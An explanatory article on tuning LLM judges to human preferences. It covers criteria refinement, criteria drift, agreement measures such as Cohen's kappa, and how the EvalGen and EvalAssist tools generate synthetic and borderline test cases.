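# Synthetic test cases for tuning LLM judges to human preferences

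## LLM judges, their criteria and the shortage of test cases

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades or compares texts according to written instructions. Companies and researchers use LLM judges to check summaries, medical answers and computer code, mainly because human readers are slow and expensive when there are many texts to check. Older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, do badly on open-ended writing because two good answers may have few words in common. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives this weakness as a main reason for the move to LLM judges.

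People who set up an LLM judge have to write criteria for what counts as a good text. They rarely get the wording right the first time, so they try it on example texts, compare the judge's answers with their own, and revise the criteria. Each example text, with any context it needs, is a test case. Varied and difficult test cases are often hard to find, so some developers now use synthetic test cases, which are written by a language model.

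### Direct and pairwise assessment

Li and colleagues write the act of judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate texts and R is the result. In direct assessment, the judge gives a single candidate a score or a label. In the version most relevant here, the judge works from a criterion, which is a question with described answer options. A criterion for news articles might be "Is the text biased?", with the options "Biased" and "Non-biased" and a sentence or two on what belongs under each. A rubric is the full set of grading instructions and may hold one criterion or many. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall verdict, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric breaks the task into yes-or-no checks.

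In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two candidates and names the better one or declares a tie. The user doesn't have to define a scale, but the result can depend on which text comes first. A common remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a changed verdict as a tie. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured the problem on 650 questions with six answers each. In the harder half of the test, all six answers came from the same model, so they were close in quality. The best judges of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of these cases. Human researchers also took longer on the close pairs, with the time per comparison rising from 7.3 to 10.4 minutes. Having the judge write its own rubric before comparing answers reduced the order-dependent inconsistency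 by 16%.

A pairwise verdict shows which of two texts the judge prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. Direct assessment does show this, but the result depends heavily on how the options are worded, so the wording needs testing.

### The refinement loop

Criteria refinement means rewriting a criterion after comparing the judge's answers with one's own. Do, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Generate, Evaluate, Iterate* with a criterion for bias, and a similar example shows the steps. Suppose an editor defines "Biased" as "The text uses loaded or emotional language". She picks a calmly written article on a gun law that quotes only three gun owners' groups. She thinks it deserves "Biased", so that is her expected label. The judge returns "Non-biased", with the explanation that the language is neutral. The editor sees that her definition left out one-sided sourcing, adds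 it, and runs the judge again. This time the judge's label matches hers, and she goes on to the next case.

The disagreement exposed a gap between what she wrote and what she meant. *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of a tool called EvalGen, found that grading also changed what people meant, an effect known as criteria drift.

People rewrite criteria in different ways. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), a study of an earlier version of IBM's judging tool EvalAssist, participants wrote criteria for whether an email was inclusive. Some spelled out what "Inclusive" and "Not Inclusive" meant, while others broadened the options to cover more cultural practices. The finished criteria differed in how specific they were and in whether they contained rules, exclusions or examples.

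The loop can reveal a gap in a criterion only if a test case falls in that gap. If the editor had tried twenty opinion columns full of angry adjectives, her first definition would have matched her own labels on every one, and she would have stopped there. Two criteria that give the same answers on every case tried look equally good, even if they disagree widely on other cases. A criterion tuned on a few similar cases may therefore fit only those. The examples people see can also narrow what they decide to ask about. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay users thought of new criteria after reading outputs, often about format and readability, but some themes they had raised beforehand became rarer. The study tentatively suggests that the concrete outputs narrowed their attention.

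The usual guard against this is to hold out some labelled cases from refinement and test the finished criterion on them once. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) labelled 540 texts by hand to tune a judge's instructions and another 108 to check the result. Many projects have far fewer labelled cases. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had 30, and used 20 for tuning and ten for checking. Its average alignment score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, but on completeness, one of the graded dimensions, disagreements only fell from seven to five.

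People often paste labelled cases into a judge's instructions as examples, and a poor mix of cases can also make the judge less accurate there. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an experiment on two question-answering benchmarks in which only the balance of "Yes" and "No" examples changed. Examples skewed towards "Yes" made the judge accept far more answers than people did, and raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on the other. An equal skew towards "No" had no comparable effect. The experiment used only one skewed set in each direction, so the size of the effect may differ for other judges.

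### Why suitable cases are scarce

Confidentiality is one cause of the shortage. Before building their tool, Do and colleagues interviewed five practitioners at a large technology company. A data scientist who worked with financial data recalled, "We only had like 20 samples from the client". The remark was about training a model, but anyone tuning a judge for the same client would have faced the same limit. Hospitals and law firms face similar restrictions.

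A product that has not launched has no users, so it has no real outputs to sample. Its developers can run the system on questions they make up, but those questions will reflect what the developers already had in mind.

Even a product with heavy traffic may produce too few failures to test a judge. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, an education company, where real failures had become rare. If one output in a thousand is bad, and a judge flags every bad output but also 1% of the good ones, then about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. A random sample of that traffic would contain almost no bad outputs. The company kept a separate pool of severe failures and used it to check that a more lenient judge still caught them.

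The cases in shortest supply tend to be borderline ones, which partly fit two or more answer options and fully fit none. An example is a factual report that gives one side the last word. Clear cases are compatible with many wordings of a criterion, whereas a borderline case makes the user decide where the line is and shows whether the judge draws it in the same place. MagicSchool's engineers did not want many borderline flags in daily operation, which is a fair objection to acting on every close call. But someone still has to decide which side of the line those texts fall on, because otherwise the result will depend on accidents of wording in the judge's instructions.

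### What selection from a pool can and cannot do

When a large collection of unlabelled texts exists, users can choose test cases from it through pool-based sampling. One method, used by EvalLM, an earlier tool for refining criteria, groups similar texts into clusters and takes a few from each. Another, active learning, looks for the texts whose labels would be most informative, often those on which a model is least certain.

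There is good evidence that such methods can find difficult cases. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three human coders label 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. They measured how divided the models were on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (evenly split). In the seven tasks on which the coders agreed most, the models' average score was 0.075 for texts the coders labelled unanimously and 0.250 for texts on which the coders disagreed. A researcher with thousands of texts could use disagreement between models to pick out the few dozen worth labelling by hand.

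Selection cannot produce a text that nobody has written, however. Suppose 2% of a system's real outputs are borderline for some criterion, and a user has 20 outputs drawn at random. Each output has a 98% chance of not being borderline, so the chance that at least one of them is borderline comes to

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33.

Two times in three, the user has no borderline case for any clustering method to find. Raising the chance of having at least one to 95% would take 149 outputs, which would still contain only about three borderline cases on average. For the client with 20 confidential samples, more outputs may not exist. Generated cases are meant to fill this gap, and Do and colleagues built a tool that produces borderline ones on request.

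### Measuring agreement

To know whether refinement has helped, the user needs to measure how closely the judge matches people. Raw agreement, the share of cases on which both give the same label, is easy to understand but misleading when one label is much more common than the other. The figures below are invented and cover 100 articles.

| | Judge: Biased | Judge: Non-biased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
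| Person: Biased | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Person: Non-biased | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The two agree on 90 of the 100 articles (4 biased and 86 non-biased), a raw agreement of 90%. Yet the judge missed six of the ten biased articles, and a judge that labeled every article "Non-biased" would also have scored 90%.

Chance agreement is the agreement to expect if both had handed out their labels at random, each in the same proportions as before. Here it is 0.10 × 0.08 for "Biased" plus 0.90 × 0.92 for "Non-biased", or 0.836. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the judge has covered:

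κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both the person and the judge had called half the articles biased, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

This also happens in real evaluations. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses, but only because it labelled every response faithful. It missed all three inaccurate responses, so its kappa is zero by the formula above.

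When several judges or several people grade the same texts, the usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels, and it also works for ordered scales such as 1 to 5. Both measures are unstable on small or unbalanced sets. Nakamura and colleagues warn that when one label is rare in a set of 100 texts, changing a single label can shift alpha greatly.

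Chance may not explain all of a published gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons with human verdicts. They found raw agreement 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa for every judge and attribute the gap to chance. But their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties. At the chance level they cite, one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. They report about 0.48, so some of the gap must come from the ties.

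### How well current judges match people

The 2026 studies disagree on how closely LLM judges match people, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. However, the labels were yes-or-no, and the coders had no training or practice round, which probably lowered the human agreement that the models were compared with.

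In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for software tasks. They compared the judge with the median of a group of human raters, and each rater with the median of the others. On how adequately a summary described a piece of Java code, the human raters had an alpha of 0.84, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.49 and 0.59. On conciseness, the human raters scored 0.56 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.01, no better than chance. On the readability of code, however, two systems that combine several judgements did about as well as people.

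Subjective qualities seem harder for LLM judges to assess. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 judges on material in eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level found among people. Most of that shortfall disappeared on the one rubric with a checkable answer. Similarly, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that judges came close to the average human ratings of sentences for sentiment but were further off for toxicity, on which people also agreed less. The choice of model affected these results more than the wording of the instructions or the rating scale did.

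Agreement can vary just as much within a single rubric. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared the majority vote of three models with the human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The overall kappa was 0.74, but individual criteria ranged from 0.34, for whether a reply embellished, to 0.97, for whether it failed to refer the user to help. Identifying which criterion to rewrite requires these separate scores.

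Better wording can close part of such a gap. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their weaker tasks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Coders and models relabelled the same 100 texts, so the gain on new texts could be smaller. Many teams don't check their judges against people at all. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly did so.

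## EvalGen: how grading outputs changes people's criteria

The idea of criteria drift comes from a 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. Shreya Shankar and four colleagues built it because developers had little help checking whether an LLM judge graded as they would. Their paper, *Who Validates the Validators?*, describes the tool, compares it with a fully automatic system and reports how nine practitioners used it. While grading, several of them changed their minds about what a good output was.

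### How EvalGen chooses its checks

EvalGen works on one prompt at a time. The developer starts with a table of outputs from running the prompt on a set of inputs, such as 100 tweets. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria in plain language, for instance that a product description contains no links. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria, and decides whether a Python function or an LLM judge should apply each one. GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate functions or sets of judge instructions for each criterion. Each candidate is used to pass or fail every output.

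While the candidate checks run, the developer grades a sample of the outputs instead of waiting. She gives each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and can add a note on what is wrong with a bad one. When she stops, EvalGen compares each candidate's results with her grades and keeps the best match for each criterion. A report card shows how well the chosen checks fit her grades.

Each grade covers the whole output. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate that fails that output drops in the ranking. A thumbs-down is less informative, because it doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Three participants in the later study found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately.

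The choice of outputs to grade also matters. EvalGen estimates how likely each output is to be bad, giving more weight to a failure on a check that most outputs pass. It then alternates between probably bad and probably good outputs. Shankar and colleagues compared this order with three others, using 16 grades each time. Random sampling gave very uneven results over ten trials, and the orders that used the estimate did consistently better. Alternating had no clear advantage over starting with the outputs most likely to be bad or with those most likely to be good.

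### Coverage, false failures and alignment

EvalGen's alignment score describes a whole set of checks. The set flags an output if at least one of its checks fails it. Two rates then compare the flags with the person's grades:

Coverage = bad outputs that the set flags / all bad outputs

False failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that the set flags / all good outputs

Adding a check can raise both rates but can never lower either, so a longer list of checks isn't automatically better. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that the set leaves alone:

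Alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. A set that flags every output has perfect coverage, but its FFR is 1 and its alignment is 0. A set that flags nothing also scores 0. Flagging outputs by coin toss gives a coverage and an FFR of 0.5 each, so the alignment is 50%, a useful baseline for the published results.

### The comparison with SPADE

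SPADE, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, writes its criteria and checks without asking the user. It then looks for the smallest set of checks that covers all its criteria and keeps the FFR under a chosen limit. The researchers ran EvalGen and SPADE on two tasks. In the medical task, GPT-3.5 Turbo extracted details such as symptoms from 84 records of doctor-patient conversations and had to leave out personal information. In the product task, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products.

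Two of the researchers graded every output by hand and found 27 bad ones in the medical task and 49 in the product task. SPADE received all of these grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task. The researchers limited false failures to 10% for the medical task but had to raise the limit to 40% for the product task, because SPADE found no workable set below that.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
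|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs, and SPADE's nine caught 24. Both sets wrongly flagged about 20 of the 51 good ones. One of SPADE's checks searched for fixed phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge to check that the description stayed positive. SPADE's result is weak, since flagging 39% of all outputs at random would have wrongly flagged about as many good ones and still caught about 19 of the bad ones.

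On the medical records, the systems tied, and both missed two thirds of the bad outputs. Their alignment was 48%, slightly below the coin-toss baseline, but they caught far more bad outputs than flagging 10% of outputs at random would have.

The product result suggests that a few human decisions about criteria can help more than many labels. But the researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria themselves, and an ordinary user might have chosen worse ones. The two systems also select checks differently, so the better criteria may not explain the whole gain.

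### What happened when practitioners graded

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues used a Twitter post to recruit nine people with experience building LLM products. Each had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud while using it. The prompt under test was an instruction to GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting any hashtags.

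Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, but they had to finish the run and start a new one to do so. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them started with the criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and gave a thumbs-down to any output with an entity that wasn't. After seeing outputs with varying numbers of proper nouns, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. A sixth participant noticed that some outputs kept the hash sign and others gave only the name, as in "Nike" for "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule about hashtags should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

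Participants also meant different things by the same hashtag rule. One wanted the tool to reject "Nike" altogether if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag. Another wanted to keep the name but remove the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the hash character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. More grading couldn't have helped the first person, because all the candidate checks for that criterion were based on the same misinterpretation.

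At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the checks aligned with their grades. Ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. The researchers attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. One participant twice graded an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, despite believing it was fine.

The study found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that they have to grade some outputs to find out what those criteria are. Two participants started by grading and found it useful, and another, who hadn't, said afterwards, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". But those who graded first also kept refining their criteria later. Labels collected along the way may therefore reflect different versions of a criterion. A judge tuned to all of them would be fitted to conflicting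 standards, unless the user went back and changed the early grades, as several participants did.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle their criteria before judging outputs. They also doubt that more time would have settled them, and compare this to how new court cases keep testing the meaning of a law. Each participant had only one short session, which is not enough to show whether more time would have helped. A criterion that changes in the first half hour could still be stable by the third half hour.

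*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports similar behaviour. The team watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores on tasks such as screening résumés. Most of them discovered their criteria bit by bit as they read, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" In response, the team designed Attune, a tool for scoring large collections of texts, to compare the texts with one another and derive a first set of criteria, which the user can then edit. Attune also tracks accuracy on texts the user has labelled. Users pick those texts themselves, for example because a score looks wrong, so the figure may not reflect accuracy on the rest of the collection.

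### Drift or overfitting?

The two participants in the proper-noun example may have learned that they didn't mind an occasional common noun, or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5 Turbo could manage. If they lowered their standard, the new criterion fits the sample of outputs better than it fits what they wanted, like a statistical model overfitted to its training data.

Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues raise this objection in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria for answers to three prompts, first from the prompt alone and then again after reading three model outputs for each. They wrote some of the new criteria to correct the outputs. After reading an answer that recommended diets she considered unsuitable, a dietitian added that advice on weight loss should not include the paleo diet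 or carb cycling. They took other criteria from the outputs themselves. After one answer opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, an expert wanted answers to give that verdict right away.

The groups' criteria also became more alike in the second round, often because they described features present in the outputs. The researchers suggest that people who see the same evidence tend to shift in the same direction. When five language models did the same exercise, their new criteria followed the outputs even more closely. They were based on what the outputs contained and, unlike the people's, included no criteria for what was missing.

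The study is good evidence that seeing outputs influences people's criteria, but it doesn't show how much of that influence is harmful. Every participant saw outputs in the second round, so some of the new criteria may have come from having more time to think. The researchers also didn't test whether a judge agreed with people more when it used the earlier criteria or the later ones.

Neither study tried outputs from a different model, which would give a better test. Suppose one of EvalGen's participants graded outputs from a model that rarely extracts a common noun. If she still accepted an occasional mistake, the looser criterion would reflect her own view, but if she went back to requiring only proper nouns, she would have loosened it to accommodate the weaker model.

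### Changing standards and noisy ratings

Some changes in people's grades come from inconsistency rather than drift or overfitting. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers used only strong ones to test their models. A person's expected labels may likewise be hardest to reproduce for borderline cases.

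Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried to separate real changes in standards from improvements in the texts. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. Participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight dimensions, including originality and clarity.

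After the first wave, the team tuned an LLM-based evaluator to the ratings. It predicted people's scores for ideas it had not been tuned on far better than a version that weighted all eight dimensions equally. The team then used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second wave from the same pool of 100 candidates per person. These ideas did not score significantly higher than the first six after the researchers subtracted each person's change in score for the human-written idea, which was the same in both waves. The second-wave ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the human-written idea's score rose by 0.44 points, so the corrected change was −0.16 points (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). Almost half of the second-wave ideas had also appeared in the first wave. Excluding them gave a corrected gain of 0.12 points, which was also not significant.

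The experiment found no lasting gain from tuning to one wave of ratings, but the title's claim that judgment drifts is stronger than the data support. The rise of 0.44 points was not statistically significant, and individual ratings were so noisy that a person's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points to show a real change with confidence. Each person's correction was also based on a single idea rated twice, and the interval is consistent with a modest benefit. The second wave had no comparison group with ideas from an untuned evaluator, which would have measured the benefit more directly.

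The same study found no significant change in how much weight people gave to each dimension, even though their scores for a given idea changed. If that holds elsewhere, a list of what matters in a text may stay valid for longer than the threshold for an acceptable one.

A much larger dataset supports that distinction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of all these votes, and for a given pair its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose when the same voter, identified by network address, judged the same pair again at least a month later. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that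 picked a winner didn't change.

These voters had become harder to satisfy, but their preferences between models held steady. The data can't show whether the voters demanded more or just noticed more flaws. They also contain no prompt texts, so harder questions could explain part of the rise, although it persisted when the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty. Standards can apparently move in different directions in different settings, since Arena's voters also became harsher, while the Duke researchers' scores, if anything, rose.

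Discovery and overfitting both remain plausible explanations for why EvalGen's participants changed their criteria. The Arena result doesn't settle the question, because the change there took months, and seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next. EvalGen's participants changed their criteria within 40 minutes, while trying to put them into words.

### Consequences for generated test cases

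EvalGen's participants graded outputs of the system they wanted to check, so any overfitting of their criteria would be to that system. Synthetic test cases come from a generator that may write differently and make different mistakes, so criteria shaped by them may fit the generator's outputs better than the system's.

The risk is small when a case only reveals a missing criterion, because one example is enough and it doesn't have to be typical. For the editor whose definition of "Biased" covered only loaded language, a generated article with calm wording and one-sided sources would have shown the gap just as well as a real one.

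Deciding how strict to be is riskier, because the decision can depend on how often each kind of text appears. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule had seen many outputs that were partly right. If a generator had written only perfect lists and very bad ones, they might never have considered the cases in between. They might also have relaxed the rule after seeing mostly half-right lists from the generator, even if the system being evaluated almost never produced such lists.

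Repeated patterns in a generator's output can affect the wording of a criterion too. Suppose every biased article it writes quotes three people on one side and nobody on the other. The editor might then add a rule about the number of people quoted. That rule would miss an article that quotes both sides equally but puts one side in the last paragraph.

One precaution is to write a first version of the criteria before looking at any cases, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend for experts. Developers can then use generated cases to find gaps, and use real outputs, if there are any, to decide how strict the final wording should be. For a product that hasn't launched, that decision has to stay provisional.

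Regrading a few early cases at the end, without looking at the first grades, also helps. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating items this way in evaluations that run over several rounds. If most of the changed grades move in the same direction, the person's standard has probably changed and the older labels need to be reviewed. If they move in both directions, noise is more likely, and rewriting the criterion to match every label would only add that noise to the judge's instructions.

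## EvalAssist: how a tool generates test cases, including borderline ones

EvalAssist is an open-source web application from IBM Research for writing and testing the criteria that an LLM judge will use. The user types a criterion into a form, puts test cases in a table and picks an expected label for each case from a menu of answer options. After a run, the table shows the judge's label, whether it matches the expected one, and a short explanation. A user who is happy with the criterion can export it as code and apply it to a large dataset. The project page lists Llama 3, Mixtral and GPT-4 among the available judges, along with Granite Guardian, an IBM model trained to detect harmful text. By April 2025 more than 700 people at IBM had used the tool, according to *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025).

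The 2024 study that included the inclusive-email task was published in its final form under the same title, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 15 practitioners ran 131 evaluations and often made their criteria too specific to suit other texts. Some also changed their expected labels after reading the judge's explanations. The test-case generator came after the study and gives users more varied cases.

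### What practitioners asked for

*Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) describes the generator and the five interviews that shaped it. One interviewee, an AI engineer, often used synthetic data to expand a client's examples, for instance from 10 question-answer pairs to 30. The other four were more reluctant. A data scientist used it for training but not evaluation, a research scientist kept it out of final evaluations, a technical architect preferred real inputs, and a senior engineer considered it a last resort.

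The interviewees worried most about circular testing, in which a model is tested on its own output. A model that judges test cases it wrote may do well on text in its own style and badly on everything else, and the test won't show this weakness. The senior engineer called synthetic data a "copy of a copy", because each round of generation can amplify a bias or add a mistake, especially in fields with little training data. The engineer also doubted that generated text could capture what people mean by words like "inclusive". Many interviewees doubted that a language model could write the ambiguous cases they most needed.

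The team drew six design goals from the interviews. Users should be able to control the prompts, choose personas such as an angry customer, and generate three to five cases to check before asking for more. The tool should also cover edge cases, explain its labels and have a simple interface. Several interviewees wanted precise control over length and tone, but others wanted prompts kept to a minimum.

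EvalAssist addresses circular testing by letting users choose one model to write the cases and another to judge them. Using different models is optional, and the later 24-person experiment used Llama 3.3 70B for both. EvalAssist does less to address the "copy of a copy" problem. *Synthetic Data for Evaluation* lists grounding in retrieved documents as a feature in its abstract, but the procedure it describes uses no real text as a starting point. It generates each case from the user's criterion, a few menu choices and what the model learned in training. The researchers planned to add example cases to the prompts later.

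### From settings to finished cases

The user fills in a short panel to generate cases. The task setting determines what kind of text the model writes, such as a summary or an answer to a question, and what context it needs. The domain sets the subject, such as healthcare or customer support, and the persona sets the voice. The length can be one or two sentences, three to five, or five to nine. The user then chooses how many cases to generate for each answer option and how many borderline ones.

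The persona can make a target label easier or harder to produce. Do and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Mini suggest personas with different levels of bias, and the news personas ranged from an objective reporter to a propagandist. A non-biased text in the propagandist's voice should be a harder test of a criterion than one in the reporter's.

Generation then takes up to three steps, each with its own prompt. If the user has asked for borderline cases, the model first receives the criterion and its answer options, and describes a borderline case by writing an extra option that lies between them. In an example from Santillán Cooper and colleagues, the criterion is "Is the text toxic?" and the options are "Yes" and "No". DeepSeek V3 added the option "Potentially Toxic", which covered sarcasm, humour that people could misread, and remarks that might cause discomfort without insulting anyone directly.

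Next, the model writes the context, if the task needs any. In the toxicity example, this was a customer's question about how to update billing information. The prompt for this step gives the task, domain and persona but leaves out the criterion, so it doesn't steer the model towards a question whose answers would be hard to judge for toxicity.

Finally, the model writes a response for each case the user requested. The prompt contains the criterion, the target option with its description, the chosen settings, and instructions to follow the target strictly and not mention the criterion. For a borderline case, the prompt uses the description from the first step instead of one of the user's options.

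Because that description starts from the user's own wording, the borderline cases change whenever the criterion does. This suits refinement, since each draft is tested near its own dividing line, but it also limits what the user can learn from the cases. For the editor whose definition of "Biased" covered only loaded language, the model would probably write a mildly loaded article, not the calm, one-sided one she needed. To find a missing criterion, she may have to try unusual personas or write some cases herself.

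*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), like *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, describes a way to generate difficult cases. The researchers gave GPT-5 pairs of policies and asked for cases that comply with one and, if possible, violate the other. These cases are difficult because two rules conflict, whereas EvalAssist looks for vagueness within a single rule. For a rubric with separate criteria for politeness and bias, the method might produce a courteous but one-sided email, which would show whether the judge scores the two qualities separately.

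EvalAssist encourages variety by setting the generating model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to 1. Even so, Do and colleagues found that repeated requests with the same settings sometimes produced mostly repetitive texts. The texts were also tidier than real ones, which often contain slang, jargon and grammatical mistakes.

### One context for each run

Each run produces only one context, so if the user asks for a toxic, a non-toxic and a borderline answer, all three answer the same question. This makes them easy to compare.

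The drawback is that ten answers from one run test the criterion on only one question. A definition of toxicity that works for replies about billing may fail for replies about a medical complaint, so testing it in several contexts takes several runs.

A shared context can also rule out the most useful cases. Santillán Cooper and colleagues describe an invented engineer, John, who is testing a toxicity check for a customer support chatbot. He finds that the judge flags replies that repeat an angry customer's words to show empathy, and he rewrites the criterion to allow this. He would not have found the problem with the printed billing question, which is polite and gives the chatbot no angry words to repeat. He would have had to run the tool again for a different question or edit this one.

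### Editing part of a case

Users can also change an existing case, including real text they have pasted into the table. They highlight a passage in the response or its context, choose one of four edits, and accept or reject the result. The model receives the whole text with the passage marked, so that the new wording fits its surroundings.

| Edit | Intended effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Same meaning in other words | "struggle" becomes "have difficulty" |
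| Elaborate | Same meaning with more detail | "gun rights groups" becomes "organizations that advocate for firearm ownership rights" |
| Shorten | Same core message in fewer words | "jobs requiring technical knowledge" becomes "tech jobs" |
| Regenerate | A different or opposite meaning | "helpful" becomes "harmful" |

Rephrasing, elaborating or shortening a passage should normally leave the judge's label unchanged. If the label does change, the judge may be reacting to wording that the user considers irrelevant. Regenerating a passage tests whether the label changes when the meaning does.

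The prompts and sample results that Do and colleagues published show why users should reconsider the expected label after any edit. The rephrasing prompt uses changing "terrorist" to "extremist" as an example to follow, but in a news report that change could affect how biased the text is. A sample elaboration turns "warm and humid" weather into a "tropical climate", although the prompt forbids new information. The shortened sample drops "humid".

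Regenerating only part of a text can produce a difficult case quickly. Santillán Cooper and colleagues start from a reply that calls a customer a "dumbass" and suggests that people who can't update their billing details shouldn't use the internet. They then regenerate only the opening, replacing the insult with a friendly offer of help. The expected label is still "Yes", because the user's definition of toxicity includes veiled offences even when a text has positive elements. A judge that gives too much weight to the friendly opening would mislabel the reply.

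### A bias criterion that let a one-sided text through

Do and colleagues illustrate the full process with another invented engineer, Jane, who wants to detect bias in news articles. Her company restricts the use of licensed data, so she generates her test cases. She defines "Biased" as "considering only one perspective" and "Non-biased" as "considering multiple perspectives". She then asks for one short borderline case in the voice of an opinion columnist and gets a text that criticises a new government policy.

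Jane expects "Biased", but the judge returns "Non-biased". According to the explanation, the text mentions more than one viewpoint, which is all her definition of "Non-biased" requires. Jane realises that a text can mention both sides and still favour one. She redefines "Biased" as "favoring one side, group, or outcome" and "Non-biased" as "shows impartiality and objectivity". She then expands the first phrase of the text, runs the judge again and gets "Biased". Next she generates the sentence "Women often struggle with technical jobs" and changes it to refer to non-technical careers. The judge labels both versions "Biased", and she starts using the criterion.

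The borderline case exposed the flaw, but Jane's checks after the rewrite are weaker. She changed the criterion and the text together, so either change might explain the new label. The correct label for all three later cases was "Biased", so a judge that gave every text that label would have passed.

Jane's new wording may well be too broad. "Favoring one side, group, or outcome" could cover an accurate report that one vaccine worked better than another in a trial. She should have tested the criterion on at least one fair article whose facts mostly support one side before using it.

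### A toxic answer that isn't toxic

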